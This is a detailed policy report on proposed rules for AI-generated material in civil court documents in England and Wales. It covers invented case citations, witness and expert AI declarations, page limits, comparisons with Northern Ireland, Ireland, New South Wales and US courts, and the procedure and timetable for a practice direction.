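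Most of the evidence of mistakes comes from Matthew Lee's list of confirmed and suspected false citations. Lee provisionally attributed 64 of the 100 entries to litigants in person and 18 to lawyers or their teams. The other 18 were mixed or unclear. Lee's count of litigants in person includes companies without lawyers and lawyers representing themselves.

The entries do not show that litigants in person are more than three times as likely as lawyers to cite a false case, because nobody knows how many documents each group files. Lee warned against this kind of comparison. Only 23 of the entries came from the County Court, the High Court or the Court of Appeal, while employment tribunals alone accounted for 24. Just five came from the County Court, but few of its judgments are published, so that low figure is weak evidence of how often false citations occur there.

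Nobody appears to have measured the burden this places on the civil courts. The nearest figures are for employment tribunals, which have their own rules. Scottish Legal News' *AI submissions blamed for 39 per cent rise in Employment Tribunal claims* reported that the backlog of individual claims grew by 55% to 64,000 in the year to March, and that judges had warned that AI was adding to the volume and complexity of submissions. By the end of June the backlog had reached about 70,000, according to EconoTimes' *Employment Judges Say AI May Complicate Claims as UK Reports Savings* (2026), but the judges described AI's possible contribution as anecdotal. AI may well make it easier to bring a claim and to write at length about it, but these figures don't separate that effect from other reasons why more people might be suing their employers.

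### A five-page limit

In a speech to legal regulators in London about a month before he became Master of the Rolls, Birss suggested a way to deal with long documents. Litigants in person would have perhaps five pages to explain their case and could attach as many exhibits as they wanted. Rose reported that he called this "incredibly simple" and added, "I propose to do it." As chair of the CPRC, he is now well placed to pursue it.

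Rose reported on a litigant in person who filed a 300-page skeleton argument, which Lee's note *Will AI Replace Lawyers?* attributes to ChatGPT. Few people would have had the time to write 300 pages before chatbots. A litigant can now produce them in an afternoon, but the judge and the other side can't read them any faster than before.

Birss noted that the Supreme Court, the Court of Appeal and some Business and Property Courts already have page limits, and asked why the courts below them do not. Those courts do have some limits. On the intermediate track, which handles many mid-sized claims, expert reports cannot exceed 20 pages unless the court orders otherwise (Solon, 2023, *The 20-page expert witness report*). This limit might well apply to the surveyor's report in the roofers' £60,000 claim.

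People have found ways around such limits in the higher courts. The Judicial Committee of the Privy Council, which hears appeals from some Commonwealth countries, had a 50-page limit. According to its *Informal consultation on word limits for written cases*, some barristers treated the limit as a target, and others adjusted their margins and font sizes. The court was considering a limit of 30 pages and 12,000 words. A word limit would be harder to evade in the lower courts too, but it would be awkward for people who write by hand.

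Unlimited exhibits are a bigger loophole. The owner could file five pages of argument and attach the other 295 as an exhibit. The rule would have to limit exhibits to documents that existed before the case, such as emails and photographs, or let judges ignore any argument in them. The rule should also apply to both sides, because it would be hard to justify giving the roofers' solicitor 20 pages to plead a case that the owner had to answer in five.

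### Guidance, a declaration or page limits

Guidance alone would be the quickest option to introduce and the least burdensome. A single page sent with the claim form could tell people to look up every case before citing it and to write their witness statements themselves. Sargeant's findings suggest it should also tell them to give a chatbot the relevant facts. That advice conflicts somewhat with protecting confidential information. The Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) announcement reminded judges not to put private information into public AI tools, and litigants would need a similar warning.

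Guidance would help honest litigants in person who read it, but many would not read it, and the Divisional Court in Ayinde found that guidance on its own was not enough even for lawyers. Guidance should still do more good for litigants in person than repeating it would for lawyers, because lawyers already knew that they had to check their citations, while a litigant in person may never have heard that a chatbot can invent a case.

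An AI declaration on every document would mainly help the judge. In February, the working group thought a declaration would at least alert the court that material might be inaccurate or fictitious, but the group reached no firm view and acknowledged that people might ignore the requirement. The declaration would not show which citations were false, so the judge would still have to check them all.

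A requirement to disclose AI use would burden the people who answered truthfully. They might worry that admitting it would count against them, and some might give up the only help they had. They could also fairly ask why a barrister using the same chatbot need not mention it. The council could answer that the barrister has a regulator, but Northern Ireland has avoided the complaint by applying the same rules to everyone.

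A declaration that the litigant had looked up each case would be more useful. Searching the National Archives' database for a case name is free and takes a minute. The search would catch many invented cases, but the database lacks many older judgments, so a litigant might wrongly conclude that a genuine case was fake. It also takes some legal skill to tell whether a real case supports the argument.

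Page limits would rule out the 300-page skeleton argument without anyone having to detect AI or admit to using it. They would not stop false citations, since five pages can contain ten of them, but the judge would have less to check. If Baroness Carr is right that AI-assisted submissions are often shorter, a limit would affect relatively few people who use AI. It might be hardest on people who don't use it, because someone who struggles to write may find it difficult to cut a long story down to five pages. Chatbots do this well, so the limit could lead more people to use them.

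Some would prefer to rely on costs orders. The former Lord Chancellor Robert Buckland argued that AI had changed the "economics of litigation" (So, 2026, *UK judges urged to apply costs regime to limit AI slop litigation*). Costs orders target people who have wasted others' time, but they come after the damage is done and have little effect on someone with no money. In small claims, judges can usually award substantial costs only against a party who has behaved unreasonably.

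Guidance and a page limit would work reasonably well together, because they deal with different problems and neither relies on litigants admitting that they used AI. Judges would need the power to allow extra pages, particularly for people with disabilities or complicated cases. The case for a general AI declaration is much weaker. A declaration has a clearer purpose in witness statements, but the form should explain in plain English what "influenced" means, since a litigant in person has no solicitor to ask.

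## How other courts regulate AI in court documents

Northern Ireland's Practice Direction 06/2026 gives litigants in person the same duties as barristers when they use AI in civil cases. Dame Siobhan Keegan, the Lady Chief Justice, signed it on 23 November, less than four weeks after the Civil Justice Council's final report, and it takes effect on 6 January 2027. The direction does not apply in England and Wales, but it deals with many of the same issues as the council's proposal. Ireland and New South Wales have made some different choices, and some American courts require lawyers to declare AI use, which the council decided against.

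### Northern Ireland's Practice Direction 06/2026

The Northern Ireland direction applies to civil proceedings from the magistrates' courts to the Court of Appeal, including cases already under way, but not to tribunals. It binds parties, lawyers, litigants in person, witnesses, experts and anyone else who prepares or submits material for the court, according to Irish Legal News' *NI*. If the roofers' claim were in Belfast, the direction would apply to both the solicitor in charge and the paralegal who ran the foreman's interview notes through a chatbot.

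The "fundamental principle" of the Northern Irish version is that responsibility lies with whoever "signs, files, verifies, adopts or relies upon" the material, and that using AI does not transfer that responsibility. The English working group reached a similar result for lawyers by insisting on a named lawyer. The Northern Irish version also covers people who have no lawyer, and it can make several people responsible for one document. Under it, the solicitor who filed the skeleton argument in the Rodney case would have been responsible regardless of whose name the firm's template put on it.

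Anyone who uses AI to generate any part of their material must ensure it is "independently reviewed and verified" before relying on it. Checking it with another AI system is not enough. The Supreme Court of Ireland's *Guidance on using AI in court proceedings* gives a good reason for this, warning that AI tools may "confirm something is true when it is not".

Ireland has a similar rule, but it sensibly lets users check AI output against original source material held inside an AI tool (McCann FitzGerald, *Practice Direction HC142*, 2026). A barrister can therefore open the cited judgment in an AI research product and read it, but cannot ask the product whether the citation is right. The Ayinde judgment already tells English lawyers to check AI research against authoritative sources, and the new practice direction could usefully add that another chatbot is not an authoritative source.

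Witnesses and experts in Northern Ireland will have to make declarations about AI, while people who prepare pleadings and submissions have an express duty to verify them. The English proposal makes much the same division.

Judges in Northern Ireland can also order a party, witness, expert or lawyer to reveal whether they used AI, how far they used it and whether anyone verified the result. The judge must consider the order necessary for the "fair disposal of proceedings" or the proper administration of justice. English judges can already ask such questions, but the guidance that encourages them to do so is addressed to judges. A litigant who reads the Northern Irish direction will know in advance that a judge may ask, and so has a reason to keep drafts. Ireland goes slightly further and expects everyone to be able to answer.

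If somebody breaks the rules, the court may reject the document, exclude the evidence, make a costs order or refer a lawyer to a regulator. Excluding evidence could decide the case against a party who has only one witness, so judges will presumably use that power sparingly.

### Where the burdens fall

The barrister John Keers, in *Where the burden falls, Northern Ireland's new AI Practice Direction*, welcomed much of the direction, including that it neither bans AI nor requires permission to use it. Keers questioned how it distributes the new duties, because lawyers must verify their pleadings and submissions while witnesses and experts must make the declarations. Keers was more concerned about litigants in person, who have the same duties as everyone else but may lack the means to meet them, and called for clearer rules and practical support.

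The point about declarations also applies to the English proposal. A lawyer who fails to verify a citation may face action from a regulator, while an honest witness only has to sign one more sentence, so witnesses don't obviously have the heavier burden. But it is unfair to make a witness vouch for software that a solicitor used without telling them. In Northern Ireland, a judge can at least order the solicitor to explain.

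The point about litigants in person is harder to answer. Suppose the warehouse owner, now in Belfast, has a chatbot draft a defence that cites two cases and summarises the law on defective work. The owner can look up the cases, but verifying the summary takes legal knowledge. A strict reading of the duty would prevent the owner from relying on the summary at all. The word "independently" is also ambiguous. It could mean checking without AI or having a second person check, and only the first is realistic for someone acting alone.

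The English plan avoids this problem for now by leaving litigants in person to later work, so it has no specific rule for their pleadings and arguments. Ireland has combined equal duties with plain-language guidance. On its page, the Supreme Court of Ireland tells people to get copies of any cases they cite, and to check that the cases are real and that their document matches the source. The UNSW Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a list of Australian court guidance, includes separate documents for non-lawyers in Queensland and for self-represented litigants in South Australia. The Civil Justice Council could publish similar guidance without waiting for a rule change.

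### The wording of the witness declaration

New South Wales' Practice Note SC Gen 23, which took effect on 3 February 2025, requires witnesses to state that generative AI was not used to generate the content of their evidence, including by altering, embellishing, strengthening, diluting or rephrasing it. The council's February proposal uses the same five verbs. The District Court of New South Wales' *Generative AI Practice Note* (2024) adopts SC Gen 23 and attaches its full text.

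Ireland has since adopted the same list. The President of the High Court issued Practice Direction HC 142, and the President of the Court of Appeal issued its companion, CA 16. Both took effect on 1 September 2026, according to the Courts Service of Ireland's *New Practice Directions issued on the Responsible Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Circuit Court's version, CC 34, also covers criminal proceedings, according to Keers.

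An Irish witness declares that generative AI "has not been used for the purposes of generating the substantive content" of the statement. In February, the working group proposed almost the same declaration, but with the lawyer signing it instead of the witness. In October, the council replaced that wording, which two other common-law jurisdictions already use, with "generated or influenced".

The night supervisor remembered the heavy rain after a chatbot suggested mentioning the weather. The supervisor could probably sign the Irish declaration but not the English one, because the chatbot prompted the sentence about rain without writing or rephrasing it.

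New South Wales deals with this kind of case more directly. Its ban does not cover work that is "merely preparatory" to drafting a statement, so a foreman could have a chatbot put old emails in date order before an interview. The CPRC could borrow that exception to answer the complaint that "influenced" covers routine preparation. But the exception would need a limit, because an AI summary of the foreman's interview is arguably preparatory too, and a solicitor who drafts from it may leave out whatever the software left out. Allowing AI to organise existing documents, but not to summarise what the witness said, would keep most of the exception's benefit.

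SC Gen 23's definition of generative AI also excludes software that only transcribes or translates. A witness who speaks little English can therefore use machine translation without breaking the ban. The accounts of the English final report leave open whether a witness in England and Wales could do the same, and a similar exclusion would settle the question.

In response to the Irish declaration, DSBA's *New High Court Practice Direction HC142* (2026), a notice to solicitors, recommends finalising an affidavit (a sworn written statement) before the witness swears it, since later changes may mean swearing it again. English witness statements are not sworn, so correcting one would take less work.

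### Experts and the court's permission

New South Wales is much stricter with experts, who may not use generative AI to draft or prepare any part of a report without the court's permission. The application must identify the program and its version, the proposed use, the expected benefit and the documents the expert wants to give the program. If the court agrees, the expert must name the program in the report and state which parts relied on AI. The expert must also keep a record of the prompts and settings and attach it to the report, unless the court waives this.

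Under these rules, a surveyor who wanted to use generative AI to sort 212 photographs of a roof for a report would probably need permission first. That seems excessive for a task the surveyor can check by looking at the photographs. The attached record is a better idea because it would let the other side's expert repeat the work. The CPRC could require such a record for AI-generated calculations without requiring permission.

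Ireland's requirements are lighter. Arthur Cox's *Responsible use of Gen AI in court documents* (2026) explains that an expert report must include a declaration that generative AI did not generate its substantive content. An expert who has used AI for drafting, analysing, interpreting or generating that content must instead explain the nature and extent of the use. Those four words are more helpful to experts than "influenced". Because Irish experts must provide either the declaration or the explanation, judges there do not have to guess what silence means, as English judges might under the October proposal.

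Chief Justice Andrew Bell of New South Wales has defended the stricter approach. *'Not a substitute': Chief Justice responds to criticisms of GenAI ban* (Neilson, 2024) reported that he wanted to prevent inaccuracies and "laziness", and that the ban would apply even to firms that had built their own models. In Lawyers Weekly's *Chief Justice not ready to scrap restrictive Gen AI rule*, he was "unapologetic" about being more cautious than other jurisdictions, but accepted that better technology might address some of the concerns.

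In *Statement regarding use of Gen AI*, Bell (2025) invited lawyers to comment on the practice note by 18 December 2025. In its own *Practice Note*, the Local Court of New South Wales adopted the note and any future amendments from 12 January 2026. The note was still current but under review on 9 June 2026, according to the UNSW Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession.

AI has improved a great deal since the note took effect, so inaccuracy is now a weaker reason to restrict its use. The case for keeping AI out of witnesses' recollections remains as strong, because a better model can rephrase a hesitant account even more fluently.

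### Declarations by lawyers

American courts provide the clearest contrast with the Civil Justice Council's decision not to add AI rules for lawyers' documents. The council's interim report quoted two examples in February 2026. In the Northern District of Texas, local rules dated 3 September 2024 require a party that used generative AI to prepare a brief (a written legal argument) to disclose this on the first page, under a set heading. The judge may then ask which parts AI prepared.

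In the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, Magistrate Judge José Arteaga's order of 15 May 2025 applies to lawyers and people representing themselves who use generative AI for any filing. They must identify the tool, explain how they used it, specify exactly which portions it generated and certify that they have verified every citation. Anyone who prepares written submissions in New South Wales must similarly confirm in the text that every citation exists, is accurate and is relevant.

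Both certificates apply only when somebody has used AI, so a lawyer who denies using it, or does not know that a paralegal did, can omit the certificates. Queensland's Supreme Court seems to have taken a broader approach, at least in the title of its 2025 practice direction, *Accuracy of References in Submissions*, which does not mention AI.

Ireland has adopted a narrower disclosure duty than its Court of Appeal first appeared to set out. In Guerin v O'Doherty (2026), a defamation case, the court refused to strike out the claim, partly because the defendant had relied on AI-generated material that cited non-existent authorities. Ms Justice Costello also set out guidelines on using AI. Mondaq's *Apparent obligation on litigation parties to disclose use of AI* read them as requiring lawyers and lay litigants to tell the court and the other parties about AI research. HC 142 adopted most of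 the guidelines but requires this disclosure only when the court asks. Within months of writing the broader guidelines, Costello, as President of the Court of Appeal, issued the matching direction for that court. Her acceptance of the narrower rule gives some support to the English position.

Singapore takes a similar approach. Its guide has applied since 1 October 2024, according to *A survey of guidance on the use of generative artificial intelligence*. Court users need not declare AI use in advance, but the court may ask them to declare that they followed the guide. American practice also varies. *New York Courts' AI Guide for Attorneys* (2026), from The Professions Cloud, a website that reviews AI tools, reported in October that New York's courts do not require lawyers to disclose AI use but expect them to verify every citation and document the check.

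HC 142 also has a procedure for correcting mistakes that would suit England. A party who notices a problem in an opponent's document should raise it first with the opponent, and then with the court if the opponent doesn't respond adequately. Parties who find a mistake in their own document must tell everyone without delay, explain it, supply a clean copy and a marked-up one, and normally pay the cost. Such an express duty would have made it much harder for the law centre in Ayinde to dismiss its false citations as "cosmetic errors".

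### The rules side by side

The English row describes the October 2026 recommendations. The Singapore and American rows describe the rules as the interim report presented them in February.

| Court or proposal | Who it binds | Documents | AI declaration | Naming the tool | Permission | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales (proposed) | Lawyers, witnesses of fact and experts; later work on litigants in person | Documents written for the civil courts | Witnesses of fact; experts if AI generated or influenced the substance | Not lawyers; experts only exceptionally, on Smith's account | No | Existing powers, from public criticism to contempt |
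| Northern Ireland, PD 06/2026 | Everyone who prepares or submits material, including litigants in person | Material for civil proceedings | Witnesses and experts; anyone else if the court orders it | The accounts mention no general duty | No | Rejecting documents, excluding evidence, costs, referral to a regulator |
| Ireland, HC 142 | Everyone involved, including litigants in person | All documents used in civil proceedings | Witnesses and experts; anyone else if the court orders it | The accounts mention no general duty | The accounts mention no such requirement | Costs, disregarding documents, striking out, referral to a regulator |
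| New South Wales, SC Gen 23 | Lawyers, unrepresented parties, witnesses and experts | Mainly evidence, written submissions and expert reports | Witnesses; authors of submissions verify citations if they used AI; experts identify AI-assisted parts | Experts, and anyone seeking permission | For expert reports and, exceptionally, exhibits | Contempt and rejection of the material, as Neilson reported |
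| Singapore's guide | Court users | Court documents | Only if the court asks | The interim report mentions no duty | The interim report mentions no such requirement | The interim report mentions none |
| Northern District of Texas | Parties filing briefs | Briefs | Yes, on the first page | Not in the quoted rule | Not in the quoted rule | Not in the quoted rule |
| Judge Arteaga, Pennsylvania | Lawyers and people without lawyers in that judge's cases | All filings | Yes, with a certificate on citations | Yes | Not in the quoted order | Referral to the state bar, fines or other sanctions |

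### Whether declarations reduce errors

None of the accounts of these rules includes evidence that declarations have reduced errors. Northern Ireland's direction has not yet taken effect, and Ireland's has operated for only three months. New South Wales and the Northern District of Texas have had their rules for longer, so they would be better places to look for such evidence.

A researcher could compare false citations in the Texas district with those in American districts that have no such rule. The comparison would need both the number of false citations and the total number of filings, and the British counts lack the second figure. It could also mislead, because a judge who sees an AI declaration may check the citations more carefully and find more false ones. Witness statements would be harder to study, because a court cannot count the hesitations that software has removed unless somebody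 kept the first draft.

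## Who has to adopt the practice direction and how far it had got by December 2026

If the practice direction goes ahead, the Master of the Rolls will almost certainly make it, and a government minister will have to approve at least part of it. The Civil Procedure Rule Committee (CPRC) will work on the text, but it has no statutory power to issue practice directions. On 1 December 2026 Keers wrote that the Civil Justice Council's recommendations were "now with" the committee. The press had reported no draft by then.

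### The council, the committee and the minister

The Civil Justice Council can only give advice. Under section 6 of the Civil Procedure Act 1997, it advises the judiciary and the Lord Chancellor, the government minister responsible for the courts. It also refers proposals for change to the Lord Chancellor and the CPRC. Neither has to accept them, and section 6 sets no deadline for a reply.

The CPRC makes the rules. By law it has between 15 and 18 members, including the Master of the Rolls as Head of Civil Justice. Between seven and ten are judges, and six are practising lawyers. The other two know the lay advice sector or consumer affairs, so they are the most likely to speak for people without lawyers. The Act reserves no seat for an expert witness.

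Before the committee makes or amends a rule, it must consult whoever it considers appropriate and, in most cases, hold a meeting. At least eight members must sign the rule. The Lord Chancellor can then allow it, or disallow it with written reasons. An allowed rule goes into a statutory instrument (a form of secondary legislation) and takes effect on a date the Lord Chancellor chooses. Either House of Parliament can annul the instrument, but very rarely does.

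The committee must also try to make rules that are "both simple and simply expressed". A rule about AI that has "influenced" a statement would be simply expressed but not simple to apply, for example for a foreman who had used a chatbot to sort old emails and had to decide whether to sign.

The Lord Chancellor can start the process too, by giving the committee written notice of a purpose that the rules should achieve. The committee must then make the rules it considers necessary within a reasonable time. A Lord Chancellor who wanted AI declarations quickly could use this power, but it doesn't cover practice directions.

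Schedule 2 to the Constitutional Reform Act 2005, *Powers to give directions*, sets out a different procedure for practice directions. The Lord Chief Justice, who heads the judiciary of England and Wales, makes them or nominates another judge to do so. The Lord Chancellor must agree to the choice of judge and, with some exceptions, to each direction, and must give written reasons for any refusal. Parliament has no vote, and the schedule does not require public consultation.

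In practice the Master of the Rolls makes civil practice directions under a delegation from the Lord Chief Justice. Notices of changes normally name the Master of the Rolls and a justice minister, who approves the changes on the Lord Chancellor's behalf. According to the Judiciary of England and Wales' *Lord Chief Justice's Statutory Delegations* (2020), only the nominated judge may use a delegated power, and that judge may seek advice and support but cannot pass the power on. The CPRC's role is consistent with this, because it discusses and settles a draft and the Master of the Rolls then makes the direction.

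Some press accounts left out the last step, the minister's approval. Carolino described a practice direction "issued by" the CPRC, and Local Government Lawyer wrote that the council had called on the committee to "introduce" one. Legal Futures more accurately described a direction "drafted by" the committee. The difference would matter if the minister objected, because there would then be no practice direction even if the committee had finished its text.

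Sir Colin Birss, who led the working group and now chairs the CPRC, would also make the direction if the delegation passed to him with his new office. That should help the proposal move quickly, because he already thinks it matters. But it would leave only the rest of the committee and the Lord Chancellor to consider the proposal afresh, with the power to stop it or insist on changes.

### What judges could do without a minister

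The Lord Chancellor does not have to agree to parts of a practice direction that consist of guidance on applying or interpreting the law, or on making judicial decisions. Much of the proposed text might fall under this exception. A paragraph explaining that barristers must check AI research against authoritative sources would apply existing law. Guidance on when to refer a lawyer to a regulator would help judges to make decisions.

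The declarations would need a minister's agreement, because witnesses and experts would have to sign something they do not have to sign now. In theory, Birss could issue the guidance for lawyers first and add the declarations once a minister had agreed to them. That would produce something quickly, but it would be the least useful part, because the Ayinde judgment has already explained lawyers' duties when they use AI. Ordinary County Court witnesses have had no guidance on using chatbots.

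Judges also cannot impose the declarations through a judgment. In *Bovale v Secretary of State for Communities and Local Government* (2009), a High Court judge tried to lay down a new general procedure for a class of planning cases, but the Court of Appeal decided that the judge had no power to do so outside the statutory process. Under section 5 of the 1997 Act, anyone who gives a practice direction by another route needs the approval of both the Lord Chancellor and the Lord Chief Justice. The Act's definition of a practice direction covers directions on the practice and procedure of any court to which the CPR apply, so a judge could not avoid the requirement by calling the document a protocol.

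The Divisional Court in Ayinde stayed within these limits because it explained duties that lawyers already had. It could not have required every future witness to sign an AI declaration, but the judge managing the roofers' claim could order the foreman and the surveyor to make declarations in that case, much as the court in Godwin had ordered the parties to follow PD 57AC.

### Which recommendations need a change to the rules

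Probably none of the proposals strictly needs a rule change. Under the 1997 Act, a rule can leave a matter to a practice direction, and the rules on evidence already do this. Rule 32.8 requires a witness statement to comply with PD 32, and rule 35.10 requires an expert report to comply with PD 35. The CPRC could therefore put both declarations in those practice directions without amending the rules.

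The Law Gazette reported that in February the working group planned to amend Part 32 itself for witnesses, but only the practice direction, PD 35, for experts. Carolino, describing the final report, mentions amending the CPR to add the experts' declaration. That could mean a new rule, but lawyers often use "the CPR" loosely to include the practice directions, so the group may not have changed its plan.

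The 1997 Act expressly allows rules to modify the law of evidence, but does not expressly allow practice directions to do so. A rule would therefore be safer if the committee wanted a statement without a declaration to be automatically inadmissible. If the judge instead decided what to do about a missing declaration, the practice direction could rely on powers judges already have. That would also be fairer to litigants in person, who are most likely to leave the declaration out.

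The table gives the smallest change that would put each recommendation into effect. These changes are inferred from the statutes and existing rules, not taken from the final report.

| Recommendation | Smallest change needed | Whether the Lord Chancellor must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Restate lawyers' duties and explain sanctions | New practice direction | Perhaps not, if the text is only guidance on the law and on judges' decisions |
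| Give guidance on witness statements and disclosure | New practice direction | Yes, for anything that goes beyond such guidance |
| Require a declaration from witnesses of fact | Amendments to PD 32 and, for trials in the Business and Property Courts, perhaps PD 57AC | Yes |
| Require a declaration from experts | Amendment to PD 35 | Yes |
| Add AI to the 2014 guidance for experts | New text from the Civil Justice Council | No, unless PD 35 also has to change |
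| Explore joint guidance and training for lawyers | Action by the regulators | No |
| Consider AI use by litigants in person | None yet; later changes depend on the council's advice | Only if the later work leads to rules or directions |

The power to give practice directions includes the power to vary or revoke earlier ones, so the Master of the Rolls could make the new direction and amend PD 32 and PD 35 on the same day. That would be sensible, because a witness who read only PD 32 would otherwise not know about the declaration.

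Directions can also apply to a single court or type of case, so the committee could test the declarations before requiring them everywhere. The Business and Property Courts would be the obvious place for a pilot, because lawyers there already certify that trial witness statements comply with PD 57AC. A one-year pilot would show how witnesses and solicitors understood the word "influenced", and judges could report whether the declarations had helped them. The pilot would show much less about small County Court claims, where many parties have no lawyer.

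The 2005 Act sets the same process for practice directions in the criminal and family courts, so the Lord Chief Justice or a nominated judge could make matching ones with the Lord Chancellor's agreement.

### How long earlier practice directions took

The pilot scheme on public access to court documents is a useful comparison because it also concerns skeleton arguments, witness statements and expert reports. The CPRC consulted in early 2024 on a wider change to the rule about which documents people outside a case can see, but later turned to a narrower scheme, which it discussed in 2025. The resulting practice direction, PD 51ZH, took effect on 1 January 2026 in the Commercial Court and two other specialist London courts. It lets people obtain many of the documents that parties rely on at public hearings in those courts.

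Almost two years passed between that consultation and the start of the pilot, but much less time passed between the committee's discussions in 2025 and the start. The AI proposal is more like the access scheme at the time of those discussions, because the Civil Justice Council has already consulted and the committee has a report that recommends a form of words for witnesses. But the access scheme was a pilot in a few courts with experienced commercial lawyers. An AI declaration for the whole civil system would affect far more people, so the committee may want to be more careful with it.

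PD 57AC, which is closer in subject to the AI proposal, took longer. A working group of judges and lawyers reported on witness statements in the Business and Property Courts in late 2019, and the practice direction applied to trial statements signed on or after 6 April 2021. The pandemic fell in between, so the delay may not be typical. PD 57AC is also long and detailed, whereas the AI declaration for witnesses might need only a sentence or two, with some guidance on what it covers.

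### From 29 October to early December

Sir Geoffrey Vos, the outgoing Master of the Rolls, endorsed the final report. In a statement that Local Government Lawyer quoted, he said it introduced "targeted safeguards where they are needed" while keeping professional responsibility in place.

Law360 reported that practising lawyers were less sure. The CPRC ought to take their complaint about the word "influenced" seriously, because it is not bound by the council's wording and can still change it.

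Mrs Justice Joanna Smith called in a speech for experts to declare AI use immediately, according to So. This suggests that some judges will start asking about AI use before any direction takes effect. But Smith helped lead the working group, so her speech is weak evidence of how other judges received the report.

The Law Society and the Bar Council are unlikely to oppose the main proposals, since both supported a declaration for witness statements. The Law Society might still object to the timing, because it wanted guidance before the declaration, and the Civil Justice Council's plan would apparently introduce much of the guidance at the same time.

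The Solicitors Regulation Authority, the Bar Standards Board and the Legal Services Board could start on joint guidance under their own powers, without waiting for the CPRC, a practice direction or a minister's agreement. However, the recommendation is only that they "explore the possibility", and a few meetings could be enough to meet it. For documents that lawyers write, where the council wants no new declaration, joint guidance may change more in practice than the practice direction will.

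Northern Ireland's direction may add a little pressure, and it gives the CPRC a finished text to compare with its own. It does not change the legal position in England and Wales, where a practice direction must follow the procedure in the 1997 Act.

By early December the press had reported no further consultation and no response from the Lord Chancellor. The CPRC usually meets about once a month and publishes its minutes weeks later, after members have approved them, so any work it did in November might not yet be public. It could have discussed the report or asked a smaller group of members to draft something. The minutes of its November and December meetings will be the first good evidence of whether it accepts the recommendations and whether it plans to consult again.

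### When the declarations could take effect

The press accounts of the report give no date, so any timetable has to be inferred from the procedure and the earlier examples. Rule changes usually take effect in April or October, often alongside changes to practice directions, but a practice direction can start at other times, as the access pilot did.

April 2027 looks too early for the whole package. The committee would have to settle the text by about February, after only three or four monthly meetings since the report, to leave time for the minister's approval and for lawyers to prepare. It could do this by copying the council's wording, but that would not answer the lawyers who asked what "influenced" means. Courts would then have to decide that case by case, at the parties' expense.

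October 2027 is more realistic. The committee could draft over the winter and spring, send the text to the minister before the summer and give law firms a few months to change their templates. If the witness declaration went into Part 32 as a rule, it would also need eight signatures, the Lord Chancellor's approval and a statutory instrument. These steps would fit into the same period.

A further consultation would probably push the start into 2028. The committee has no statutory duty to hold one for a practice direction, and the working group has already heard from lawyers and experts. But nobody has consulted the public on the October wording, which differs from the February version in who signs and what they declare. A consultation of perhaps six weeks on the text of the witness declaration alone would be worth the delay if it produced a clear list of what witnesses may do with AI.

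The committee could also wait for the council's work on litigants in person, or for the review of the disclosure rules in PD 57AD. Neither seems a good reason to delay the whole practice direction, because the committee could add guidance on both subjects later.

If the roofers started their claim now, the two sides might exchange witness statements in summer 2027 and go to trial that winter. On the October timetable, the foreman would not need to sign an AI declaration, provided the new requirement applied only to statements signed after it took effect, as PD 57AC did. If the trial slipped into 2028 and the foreman had to make a second statement about the repairs, that statement would need a declaration. The solicitor would be wise to keep the recording of the first interview, because the foreman will probably reread the first statement before making the second and could repeat any phrase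 that a chatbot put into it.
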